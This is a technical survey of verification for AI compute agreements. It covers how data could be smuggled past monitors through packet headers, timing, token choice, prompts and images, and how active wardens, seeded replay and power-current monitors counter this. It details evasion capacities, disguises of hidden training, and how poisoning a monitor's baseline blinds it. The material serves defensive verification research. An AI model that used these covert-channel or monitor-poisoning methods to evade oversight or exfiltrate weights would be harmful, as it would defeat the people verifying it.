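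Thiergart and colleagues are less optimistic than MIRI about retrofitting. They focus on requirements that companies have to plan years ahead, such as building work, and write that such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". They leave open how much shielding the racks need, whether to isolate individual racks, rooms or whole buildings, and how to separate shared power and cooling.

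Their aim differs from a verifier's, which explains part of the disagreement. They want to keep secrets from a spy who may need only a few bits, such as an encryption key, while MIRI accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second and makes up for weaker shielding with jamming. But the company has an easier task in one way, because it controls its own building and wants the shielding to work. A verifier has to assume that the operator will loosen a seam or add a cable as soon as it is unobserved. Still, an operator that already wants shielded racks against foreign spies would have less reason to object to a verifier's enclosure.

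Prefabricated shielding could shorten the work. WBDG, an online library of construction standards, lists a US military building specification for demountable, transportable or modular TEMPEST enclosures. But Cankaya considers TEMPEST-grade rooms unsuitable for mass deployment, and says it is an open research problem to design a simpler enclosure that manufacturers could produce quickly.

No published test from 2026 appears to cover MIRI's design, or anything like it, around a working AI pod. The case for the design rests on MIRI's three-week desk study, physical calculations, and experiments on separate parts under other conditions. This is good evidence that the design can block radio signals sent by software on unmodified machines, since even modest shielding has a large margin against them. The evidence is much weaker that it can close the low-frequency gap in power cables or stop hidden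 transmitters, because the verifier relies on sensors and inspectors to find transmitters and nobody has measured their detection rates.

Cankaya's list of open problems includes demonstrating look-through jamming on real hardware, developing power filters suitable for mass production, and holding a trial in which experts try to run undeclared work and get the results out. The jamming demonstration would be cheap, because it needs little more than antennas, sound sensors and ordinary circuit boards. If an agreement came before these tests were done, MIRI would start with defences against radio emissions from standard components and signals on power lines, which an operator can use without hiding any hardware, and add the other defences as manufacturers increased production.

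## Can data be hidden in the headers, timing or light of monitored traffic?

Even if shielding, searches and seals make the tapped frontend link the only way in or out of a pod, the operator can still hide data on that link. If the tap hashes only the text of requests and answers, the hashes don't cover how the operator's machines package the text, the timing and order of the packets, or most properties of the light in the fibre. Without countermeasures, these channels could carry from a hundred bits to gigabits per second. But they are easier to control than radio or sound, because every packet passes through a device that can rewrite it.

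### Messages in packet headers

A packet consists of a payload, such as a piece of an answer, and several headers with addresses and other data for the machines that relay it. If a tap hashes only the payloads, the operator can hide a message in the headers. Software picks some header values at random, and operators rarely keep them, so somebody would have to start storing all the headers if the tap hashed them too. Cankaya expects this would roughly triple the storage needed.

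Xing, Kang and Chen, in *NetWarden* (2020), measured how much several header fields can hide, and Cankaya and colleagues calculated the figure for source ports:

| Field | Purpose | Room for a hidden message | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification number | Reassembling split packets | 16 bits per packet | Replace it with a random number |
| Receive window | Telling the other machine how much more data it may send | 16 bits per packet | Clear the lowest digits, which leaves some room |
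| Acknowledgement number | Confirming which data have arrived | 11 bits per packet | Hold back partial confirmations |
| Initial sequence number | Starting the numbering of data in a connection | 32 bits per connection | Start from a random number and shift the later ones to match |
| Source port | Identifying the program that opened a connection | About 15 bits per connection | Replace it with a random number and translate the replies back |
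| Padding | Filling up short packets | Depends on the packet | Set it to zero |

Cankaya and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that every token of an answer leaves in its own packet. A pod of 576 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would then send about 1.15 million packets a second. The packets' identification numbers alone could carry 18 megabits per second, more than the roughly 13 a pod needs for low-communication training. The 174 pods of a large site could together send out a 1-terabyte model this way in 42 minutes. Packing ten tokens into each packet would cut these rates tenfold, but they would still be far too high.

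### Gaps, order and light

An operator can also send a message in the gaps between packets, for instance by making a long gap stand for 1 and a short one for 0. Software can do this only slowly. Zander, Armitage and Branch describe a channel that carries just over 100 bits per second, depending on the traffic. The channel is hard to detect. A test that wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of normal traffic caught only about 9 per cent of these channels.

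Hardware that controls every bit on the cable can send hidden data much faster. In *PHY Covert Channels*, Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014) changed the gaps between packets on a 10-gigabit link by less than a microsecond, too little for software at either end to detect. They sent 81 kilobits per second over thousands of miles of a US research network, across nine hops and alongside other traffic, with under 10 per cent of the bits wrong. Correcting the errors would lower that rate. With 10 per cent random errors, the theoretical limit is about 43 kilobits per second, more than eight times the 5 in MIRI's example.

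The order of packets can carry more data. Most research on hidden channels considers a single connection, but as Cankaya and colleagues point out, an AI operator controls all the traffic leaving the data centre and can choose which connection's packet goes first. If 1,000 connections each have one packet waiting, the packets can be sent in 1,000! orders, and choosing one conveys log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500.

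Short fibre links usually carry data only in the brightness of the light, so an operator could hide extra data in its polarisation (the direction in which the light wave vibrates) or its phase (the position of the wave in its cycle). There appears to be no published rate for hiding data this way on a data-centre link. But ordinary long-distance equipment sends hundreds of gigabits per second using phase and polarisation, so the rate could be very high with a modified transmitter.

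A passive tap splits off some of the light and lets the rest continue, so it would not stop data hidden in the light. An active tap would, because it re-sends the data with a new laser, as MIRI's converters do.

### From the prisoners' problem to NetWarden

A device that re-sends traffic can also clean up the headers and the timing. Security researchers call such a device an active warden, after the prisoners' problem, a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange, so they have to hide the plan in harmless-looking text. An active warden also rewrites the letters, keeping the meaning but changing details that could hold a code. Fisk and colleagues built a software version for internet traffic in the early 2000s, designed to remove any variation that the traffic doesn't need in order to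 work.

A warden that rewrites everything doesn't have to find the hidden message first, which is a big advantage because detection is unreliable. *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (Li and Song, 2026) found that existing detectors don't work consistently across applications, and that some raise many false alarms.

Rewriting traffic to remove hidden data is also difficult. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025) note in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels* that each countermeasure is closely tied to one method of hiding data, which makes general countermeasures hard to design, especially at large scale. A verifier could make rewriting easier by allowing only a few simple protocols on the link.

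NetWarden is good evidence that a warden can keep up with data-centre traffic. Xing and colleagues programmed a commercial switch with 32 ports of 100 gigabits per second each. Their defences added 3 to 101 nanoseconds of delay on the switch, and each port still carried about 99.98 gigabits per second. The switch could track 200,000 connections at once.

Messages hidden in the gaps between packets took more work to block. When a statistical test flagged a connection as suspicious, NetWarden held back its packets and released them in bursts, so an accomplice could do no better than guess the message. This made transfers take 9.8 per cent longer on average. Xing and colleagues reduced the increase to 0.06 per cent by having NetWarden confirm packets on the receiver's behalf, so that the sender did not slow down.

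This part of NetWarden ran on an ordinary server and could handle only 4.5 gigabits per second. A verifier re-timing all traffic would have to send everything through it, but the pod in the example needs only about 2 gigabits per second for its answers.

Other results look less reassuring for AI verification. Xing and colleagues tested their defences against a thief who wants to steal a 2,048-bit encryption key. They could reduce the receive-window channel only from 16 bits per packet to 2. At 1.15 million packets a second, that would still leak 2.3 megabits a second. A warden could avoid this by ending each connection itself and opening a new one on the other side, since it would then set its own window values.

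Xing and colleagues also assume that the warden is trustworthy. Between rival states, whoever controls the warden could use it to send hidden messages too.

### The gateway, step by step

Cankaya and colleagues adapted the active warden for two parties that distrust each other. Their gateway stands between the outside world and the accelerators, just behind the machine that removes the public internet's encryption. On a large site it would probably consist of many smaller devices, perhaps one per pod. It handles an outgoing packet in four steps:

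1. Before the packet arrives, one device from each party takes part in generating a long list of random values.
2. The warden sets the padding to zero and overwrites the source port, sequence number and similar fields, using the next values on the list. It records the changes in a table, at about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.
3. The warden holds the packet in a buffer and sends it out on a fixed schedule. This removes the original gaps, and the new laser removes any message in the light.
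4. A separate processor hashes the payload for the verifier. A device controlled by the operator re-times the hashes, so that the gaps between them can't carry the operator's secrets.

Incoming packets go through much the same process in reverse. Holding packets in the buffer for 10 to 100 milliseconds adds little delay for a chat service, since a model takes tens of milliseconds to produce each token. The warden also needs little memory, since a full 10-millisecond buffer on a 100-gigabit link holds 125 megabytes.

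### Why neither party may choose the random values

Sequence numbers have to be random, because if the warden set them by a fixed rule, outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. Neither party can be allowed to choose the numbers alone.

If the operator chose the random values in the headers, it could replace them with an encrypted message, since well-encrypted data look random. If the verifier chose them, its equipment could hide the operator's secrets there in the same way, for an accomplice outside to read.

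Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. Each party's device picks a string of bits and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, the devices reveal their strings and combine them with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one party picked its string at random and kept it secret until the reveal. Without the commitments, the party that revealed second could choose its string to produce the result it wanted.

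The second party can still see the result before it reveals its own string, so it could pretend its device had failed whenever it disliked the result. But the devices generate the values in bulk, so each faked failure would convey only about one bit for a whole batch. The other party would also notice repeated failures.

If the operator encrypts traffic inside the data centre and chooses the keys freely, it can hide a message in the keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the parties could also generate the keys with a coin flip.

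### What re-timing leaves open

Releasing packets on a schedule limits the timing channel but doesn't close it. In 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can send a billion bits, or 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. The operator decides how many packets to supply for each window, and can therefore convey

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits per window

With 100 windows a second, that comes to 1.9 kilobits per second. Three such links would exceed MIRI's example of 5.

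The operator can hide more data if it can vary the number of packets in each connection separately. With 1,000 connections, the possible combinations can encode about 10,700 bits per window, or 1.1 megabits per second.

Packet order can convey far more than that. Suppose each of the 1,000 connections supplies 625 packets per window, and the warden sends them in the order they arrived. The order can then convey about 6.2 million bits per window, or 620 megabits per second. This is a theoretical limit for a full link and a receiver just outside the gateway. But even if the link carried only 2 gigabits per second, packet order could convey over 10 megabits per second.

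Cankaya and colleagues would remove both kinds of choice by having the warden send a fixed number of packets for each connection in every window, always with the connections in the same order. Every window would then look alike from outside, as long as the same connections stayed open.

Sending at a constant rate uses extra bandwidth, because the warden must send dummy packets when it has no real ones. Frontend links usually have enough spare capacity for these. *NetShaper*, a system that protects traffic from eavesdroppers who study packet sizes and timing, similarly trades off privacy, bandwidth and delay.

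The operator could also try to smuggle data out using the dummy packets. If it holds back a token, the customer receives a dummy instead, so an accomplice posing as a customer could read dummies and real packets as 0s and 1s. The warden could prevent most of this by collecting several tokens before it starts sending and by recording any unexpected dummy as a fault.

The opening and closing of connections can still carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to allow much less covert bandwidth but don't give a figure, and it may not be negligible. They assume 10,000 requests a second for a site with 100,000 accelerators. If the operator could choose which of ten time windows to close each connection in, each request would carry 3.3 bits, for a total of 33 kilobits per second across the site. That is about 190 bits per second for each pod, enough to send a ten-page research result in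 about ten minutes. The warden could reduce the rate by closing connections only at set times, such as once a second, but finished connections would then stay open longer.

Cankaya roughly estimates the covert bandwidth of a well-controlled frontend at around 100 bits per second. Cankaya calls the numbers behind this estimate "informed guesses at best", and considers the real figure the most important open question about whether frontend taps are enough on their own. Keeping the total that low would also require blocking data hidden in the content of answers, which header cleaning and re-timing don't affect.

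### Faked hardware faults

An operator can also hide a message in the choice of where to cut off an answer, and blame the cutoff on a hardware fault. Replay wouldn't expose this, because the tokens the customer did receive are genuine.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity from Meta's records of training Llama 3. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators, or about one per 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a site with 200,000 accelerators would have 96 failures a day. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, each stopping point conveys at most log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits. The total is roughly 1 kilobit a day, so a ten-page result would take about three months to send.

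The operator can also send data by choosing which answers to interrupt. A site of this size running at full speed would produce over four billion answers of that length a day. Choosing 96 of them conveys another 2.6 kilobits, which is still very little.

The estimate depends much more on how many failures the verifier accepts as normal. Meta's figure covers interruptions during training, and Cankaya and colleagues found no equivalent figure for inference. Software errors and timeouts could be far more common than hardware faults. If the verifier accepted one broken answer in 10,000, the stopping points could carry 5.6 megabits a day, enough for a ten-page result every half hour.

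A verifier could look for suspicious failure rates in the recorded traffic. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the warden could cut off some answers itself, so a receiver outside couldn't tell its failures from the operator's. This would add noise to the hidden message, but some honest customers would lose their answers.

### A simulation, not yet a device

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway but not built it, and they write that it still needs empirical validation. Their Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about a twentieth of the 770 megabits per second that Cankaya calculates for the answers from a unit of 256 Nvidia H100 accelerators.

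Speed is probably a smaller obstacle than showing that the shared random values, the fixed schedule and the hashing work together while experts try to get data past them. NetWarden ran at nearly full speed on a real switch, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a Google system in which one server can process 37 gigabits per second.

Cankaya estimates that active taps for a site with 200,000 accelerators would cost $885,000 in materials, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01 per cent of the cost of such a site. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months with a single AI server.

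No one appears to have published an account of a working gateway. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, still described the technical verification tools as not ready to deploy on 1 December 2026.

### Why links between accelerators are harder to tap

A pod that takes part in a larger training run also has fast links to other pods, and an operator could hide data on those too. Cankaya calculates that the unit of 256 accelerators could have 204.8 terabits per second of capacity on such links, over 250,000 times its frontend traffic.

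Accelerators in a training run often have to wait for each other's data, so delaying every packet by 10 milliseconds could slow the run badly. Cankaya therefore prefers passive splitters for the links between accelerators. They add practically no delay, but they can't rewrite headers or change packet timing.

Splitters also take light from the link, and many links have little to spare. Cankaya expects splitters to work on typical fibre links between pods. The cheaper fibre common inside pods has too little spare light for them with standard cabling. In Google's pods, light travels both ways through the same fibre, and the parts that separate the two directions already use up much of the spare light.

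Passive splitting does not work on copper cables, which connect the accelerators in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. A tap has to reconstruct the electrical signal and send it on, which currently adds about 60 nanoseconds at each hop and could add more on faster links. Such a tap would also require help from chip manufacturers, and Cankaya expects them to need at least a year to prepare before they could start production.

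The links between pods could leak the most. At full load, with 4,096-byte packets, the unit in Cankaya's example could exchange 6.25 billion packets a second with its neighbours. Hiding one bit in each header would give the operator a hidden channel of 6.25 gigabits per second, several hundred times what low-communication training needs. If the verifier permits such links without cleaning their traffic, it has to treat the connected pods as a single unit.

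## Can data be hidden in prompts and model answers?

The gateway cleans the packaging of an answer but doesn't change the text, so an operator can also hide data in the words. A language model writes an answer one token at a time and picks each token partly at random. Software that controls how tokens are picked can use a hidden message in place of the randomness.

Suppose a model gives "big" and "large" equal probability as the next word. The operator's software can pick "big" to send a 0 or "large" to send a 1, and the customer sees a normal answer either way. The operator then runs a copy of the same model outside the data centre to find where the software had a choice, and reads off the bits.

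Inspecting the text does little to reveal hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that filters for odd-looking text miss messages that only use words the model finds plausible. They also cite a 2002 proof that, if basic cryptography works, a sender can in principle hide messages from any practical test of the text. The best methods hide almost one bit of data for each bit of randomness in the text. At the 2.7 bits per token implied by Llama 2 13B's perplexity, a site producing 400 million tokens a second could leak 1.1 gigabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in about two hours. Chat models are probably more predictable, which would lower the rate.

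### Replay with an agreed seed

Replay removes most of this freedom if the operator can't choose the random numbers. Computers generate such numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole series. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, the pick works like this:

1. The model gives each token *i* in its vocabulary a score, *l*ᵢ.
2. The seed determines a random number for each token, *g*ᵢ.
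3. The program picks the token with the highest total, *l*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ, where the temperature *T* sets how much the random numbers count.

Once the model, prompt, settings and seed are fixed, only one token is correct at each position. To check an answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in a single pass. This gives the scores for every position at once and is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again.

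An operator that picked its own seeds could keep trying new ones until an answer began with the tokens it wanted, and the answer would still pass replay. For the first token, this takes almost no computation, because the model's scores stay the same and the software only repeats the draw. At 10,000 requests a second, even 3 bits per answer would be 30 kilobits per second. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds and a limit on retries. The coin-flip protocol in the gateway could supply the seeds.

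### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

An accelerator splits long sums into pieces in a way that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). Token scores therefore differ slightly from run to run. This usually changes nothing, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models in *MarginGate* and found that changing the batch size changed between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of tokens, even with the randomness switched off.

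Replay still detects large deviations well. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured how far each token fell short of the one the verifier would have picked with the same seed. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine set-ups each, with about a million tokens per set-up. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When the provider secretly ran a cheaper version of the model, with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to detect the change almost every time. The method requires nothing extra from the operator, and the verifier needs only a single pass.

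The test worked less well when the verifier's hardware differed from the provider's. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic version could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although other ways of combining the scores helped. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

The paper's second method compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But it can't find hidden messages, because an operator can write any text and then run the declared model over it to produce matching numbers.

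### What the tolerance leaves

A verifier that allows for the rounding differences in honest computation must also accept some dishonest choices. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how many bits those choices could carry. They studied a thief who takes over a company's servers to steal a model, but an operator has the same control over its own servers.

They ran four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For each token, they estimated how likely it was that small errors in the scores would lead the model to pick it. A token above a set likelihood counted as safe. One below it counted as suspicious if it was among the model's highest-ranked tokens (roughly the first eight in the main results) and as dangerous otherwise. They then counted the tokens that would have been acceptable at each position. If *n* tokens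 are acceptable, choosing one conveys at most log₂(*n*) bits, whatever code the sender uses.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this cut the channel to less than 0.5 per cent of its capacity without verification, a slowdown of more than 200 times. The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The rate is below 10⁻², or one token in 100, in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000, in the list of contributions. The first would mean up to five false flags in a 500-token answer, and the second about one false flag in every 20 such answers.

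The 200-fold slowdown is also relative to a sender who can use any token in the vocabulary, which gives about 17 bits per token but would produce gibberish. Compared with a sender who writes natural text at 2.7 bits per token, the slowdown is only about 30-fold.

Cankaya and colleagues scale the result up to a large site. They take 0.5 per cent of 17 bits, round it to 0.1 bits per token, and get

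0.1 bits per token × 2,000 tokens per second × 200,000 accelerators = 40 megabits per second

This assumes that every accelerator is working at full capacity, which is unlikely for long, and that the operator controls every answer. Such control is more realistic for an operator than for a thief, because the operator runs the network outside the gateway and can read every answer on its way to the customer. The verifier would have to reduce the leak another 8,000-fold to bring the whole site down to 5 kilobits per second.

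An operator that used the whole allowance would also leave a trace in every answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) built a test for such traces in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. It looks for wrong tokens that scored far below the right one, which rounding rarely causes. A running score starts at 1, rises when such tokens turn up in more answers than in honest traffic, and falls otherwise. The alarm goes off at 200, a level chosen to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. A simpler rule that raised the alarm at the first such token gave false alarms in at least 98 per cent of honest runs of 250 answers.

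The new test worked better when the sender didn't know the seed. Without it, the sender couldn't tell which tokens would narrowly miss being chosen, and the test caught every run on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A sender who knew the seed could use only near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the test still caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. Across the 200,000-accelerator site, a leak at that rate would total 12 megabits per second.

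Checking more answers might catch this too, but the test depends on a sample of traffic recorded when the servers were known not to be smuggling data. A monitored operator could make that sample noisier, for instance by mixing types of accelerator, and then hide more data in later traffic without being detected.

Keeping the random numbers away from the operator's software would help. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the accelerators could send the scores of about 50 leading tokens to the gateway. The gateway would then add a little noise, enough to outweigh the rounding differences, and choose the token itself. They expect this to add microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds each token takes, but nobody appears to have built it.

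### Exact replay

If replay matched bit for bit, the verifier wouldn't have to tolerate any deviation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, by Cankaya (2026), argues that exact replay is possible because most of the noise isn't random. The same type of accelerator with the same software and batch size produces the same bits every time.

Cankaya tested this on several Nvidia accelerators with unmodified software and models from the Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families. Different cards of the same type gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their contents never did. The only real randomness came from atomic additions, in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. This affected Kimi-K2-Thinking and one way of running a compressed Qwen3 8B. Using different software fixed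 the problem for the Qwen model.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates an accelerator's rounding on ordinary processors, so that a verifier doesn't need the operator's hardware. It reproduced a full pass through Qwen3-4B, a small model, with every bit correct. But with Nvidia's own mathematics library on an H100, 38 per cent of the values in one step differed for a 100-token input, because the library used unpublished code. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most frontier models.

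Other researchers are less confident that outputs can be reproduced exactly. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls exact reproduction infeasible and checks only that the deviation stays within a limit. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated 20 runs on a GPU with the same model and input, and four gave different tokens. Its method gives the verifier a cryptographic proof instead of a rerun, but producing one for Llama 2 70B took about 13.9 hours per inference. These results show that an operator has to set up its system for exact replay and test it. They don't refute Cankaya, who found repeatable results only under fixed conditions.

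Recording the batch size has a weakness that Cankaya doesn't measure. The operator could choose a batch size that tips near-ties between tokens one way or the other, and replay with the recorded batch size would still confirm every token. If one token in 100 is close enough to tip and each of those conveys one bit, the site could leak up to about 4 megabits per second. The real rate would probably be much lower, because one batch size applies to every request in the batch.

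Batch-invariant software closes this gap by adding numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch size. It used to be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed it cut a whole batch's throughput by 56 per cent, and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 per cent. The newest system, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), is far faster. It served Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with only 4 to 17 per cent more time per token than the standard settings. But Cankaya points out that the answers then no longer reveal the batch size, so a verifier can't use them to detect undeclared requests in the same batch.

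An operator could also hide data in a model that leaves the site, using the last digit of each parameter to store one bit, or 70 gigabits in a model with 70 billion parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 of the fine-tuning steps it tested bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with a slowdown of 9 to 13 per cent. Exact reproduction has not been tested on a full training run with thousands of accelerators.

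### What the operator would have to log

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what someone needs for an exact rerun, and warns that even a complete list doesn't guarantee a match. Together with Cankaya's list, it gives roughly these items:

- the exact model file, including how its parameters were rounded
- the full prompt, and the template and tokenizer that turned it into tokens
- the type and number of accelerators, and how the model was divided among them
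- the version of every piece of software involved, including any custom code
- the seed, temperature and other settings for picking tokens, and the rule for ending an answer
- the batch size at every step, and the lengths of the other requests if the software mixes the reading of prompts with the writing of answers
- any stored results that the software reused from earlier requests.

Most of these items rarely change, so the operator can record them once. The batch size adds one number per step. Reused results are harder, because a rerun may also need the history of earlier requests. An operator could simplify this by switching off reuse, but would then have to compute more.

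Some outgoing data, such as temperature readings and precise timestamps, can't be replayed. Cankaya and colleagues leave these to the agreement's rules, which would have to ban or limit them.

### How many answers to replay

Exact replay would make it very risky to hide data in every answer, because the first random check would expose it. This would stop most of the 40-megabit leak. Small leaks would still get through, because the verifier can replay only a sample of the answers.

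The 200,000-accelerator site can produce roughly four billion 8,000-token answers a day, and a single answer could contain a whole ten-page research result. The operator wouldn't have to disguise the result if it went to an accomplice posing as a customer and no filter scanned the text. If the verifier replays 3,200 answers a day, the chance of picking that one is about one in 1.3 million.

Regular use is riskier, but the operator could still replace about 2,600 answers a day and have an even chance of going undetected for a year. That amounts to 20 million tokens a day, or 4 kilobits per second. Ten times as many checks would reduce this rate tenfold.

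More checks are feasible. By Cankaya's figures, emulating 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about 30 server processors. Emulating 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would take several thousand, still few compared with 200,000 accelerators. Replaying every answer, however, would take a large share of the site's own computing power. If exact replay works on frontier models as it has on smaller ones, it can therefore prevent bulk theft of models through this channel at production scale, but it can't prevent the channel's use for secret research.

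### Prompts and uploaded files

Replay doesn't help detect data hidden in prompts, because a prompt is whatever the customer typed and there is no correct version to compare it with. An operator posing as a customer can use the same word-choice method to hide a message in a normal-looking prompt, and software inside the pod can extract it.

Prompts can carry large amounts of hidden data. Cankaya cites an average prompt length of 5,400 tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. If the operator sent 1 per cent of 10,000 requests a second, using prompts of this length with 2.7 bits hidden in each token, it would bring in about 1.5 megabits per second. At that rate, bringing in a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take four and a half days.

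Images hold far more. Changing the last bit of each colour value in a 10-megapixel picture stores 30 megabits without visibly altering it, so about 19,000 pictures could hold the same model. If customers may upload encrypted archives, the operator can put the data in those instead of hiding it in pictures.

The gateway could rewrite incoming data to remove hidden messages. This looks feasible for pictures. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* mentions published methods that erase hidden messages with barely perceptible noise. Rewriting text is harder, and Cankaya leaves that problem open. The gateway would have to rephrase each prompt in real time without changing its meaning, but a model asked to find a bug, for example, must receive the exact code.

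A verifier could still make it harder to bring in a whole model. The agreement could require separate pods for uploaded files and limit how much text each of the other pods receives. More frequent memory wipes would also help. With weekly wipes, the operator in the example could use its smuggled model for two and a half days a week, but if the whole site were wiped daily, less than a quarter of the model would arrive before the next wipe. Instructions for an approved model, however, are only a few sentences long, so neither wipes nor limits on text would keep them out.

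## Can other instruments catch the hidden computation itself?

If a few hundred bits per second can always escape, a verifier can look for the computation that produces the smuggled data. A ten-page research result takes seconds or minutes to smuggle out, but a model may have used electricity, memory and accelerator time for days to write it. An operator can leak the result as slowly as it likes, but if it reduces the computation, it gets less out of it.

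Some of the emissions that leak data can also serve as evidence. For example, the current in a supply cable can carry a message to the operator's receiver, but a verifier can also measure that current to learn what the chip is doing.

### Recognising work by its current

The best measurements come from Kimpson's experiment with a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours while it ran a small, 168-million-parameter language model. Reading prompts, writing answers and idling counted as declared work, and everything else, including training, counted as undeclared.

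A verifier can't collect examples of every disguise an operator might invent. Kimpson therefore used a one-class model, which learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags whatever looks different:

1. Software cuts the recording into windows of 5 seconds and calculates 25 features of each, such as how the signal is spread over different frequencies. The features ignore the overall strength of the current.
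2. The model scores how unusual each window is compared with recordings of the declared work.
3. A second set of recordings fixes the threshold, so that 5 per cent of its windows lie above it.
4. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

Kimpson then ran training under five kinds of disguise. Some mixed it with declared inference, and others changed its rhythm or limited its power. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows for every kind. In a continuous test, declared inference alternated with 188 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

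The false-alarm result doesn't rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy chip, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and the test included less than half an hour of declared inference. The disguises also weren't designed to beat this detector. In the hardest case, where training and inference ran side by side, the lowest score was 0.658, not far above the threshold of 0.629.

An earlier experiment on the same type of chip included a better disguise. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* trained a classifier on labelled examples from 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The classifier distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen, but one unfamiliar disguise reduced its detection of training to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in the current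 when the model updates its parameters raised this to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson's recordings don't include that disguise, so it remains unknown whether the one-class model would catch it. All four disguises in the earlier experiment slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent.

Software can read similar information from the chip itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses once-a-second readings from nine counters built into every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation. This is much cheaper than fitting probes, but the operator controls the software that reports the counters and could replay old readings.

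### A meter for the whole building

A meter on a building's power supply would need far less equipment than a probe on every accelerator. In ordinary training, the accelerators compute together and then exchange their results, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and it works with a meter that takes two readings a second.

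When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of observations. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs. The disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

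All the power readings in this study were simulated. Only the figures for the disguise's overhead come from real training, which was small-scale. The method detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

Current sensing and the defences against leaks can interfere with each other. Nearly all the useful signal in the H200's current lies below 20 kilohertz, and MIRI's survey proposes adding noise below 10 kilohertz to every power cable to mask hidden messages. A monitoring sensor would have to sit on the rack's side of the device that adds the noise, or receive a copy of the noise and subtract it.

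A hidden data route doesn't directly weaken current sensing, because the chip draws current however its results leave the building. An unmetered power line is a greater concern. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current that the H200 draws through its circuit-board slot. For whole sites, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* suggests combining grid readings with meters inside the facility to check for diverted power.

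### When a silent monitor is blind

The verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's chips, where the operator controls the software. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as permitted work.

This takes very little training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows of threshold recordings, detection of the hardest disguise fell from 100 per cent to zero. The monitor also raised fewer alarms on declared work than before, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong.

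An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the recordings used to set the threshold included idling but those used to train the model did not, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Leaving idling out of both sets was much easier to notice, because the monitor then sounded the alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

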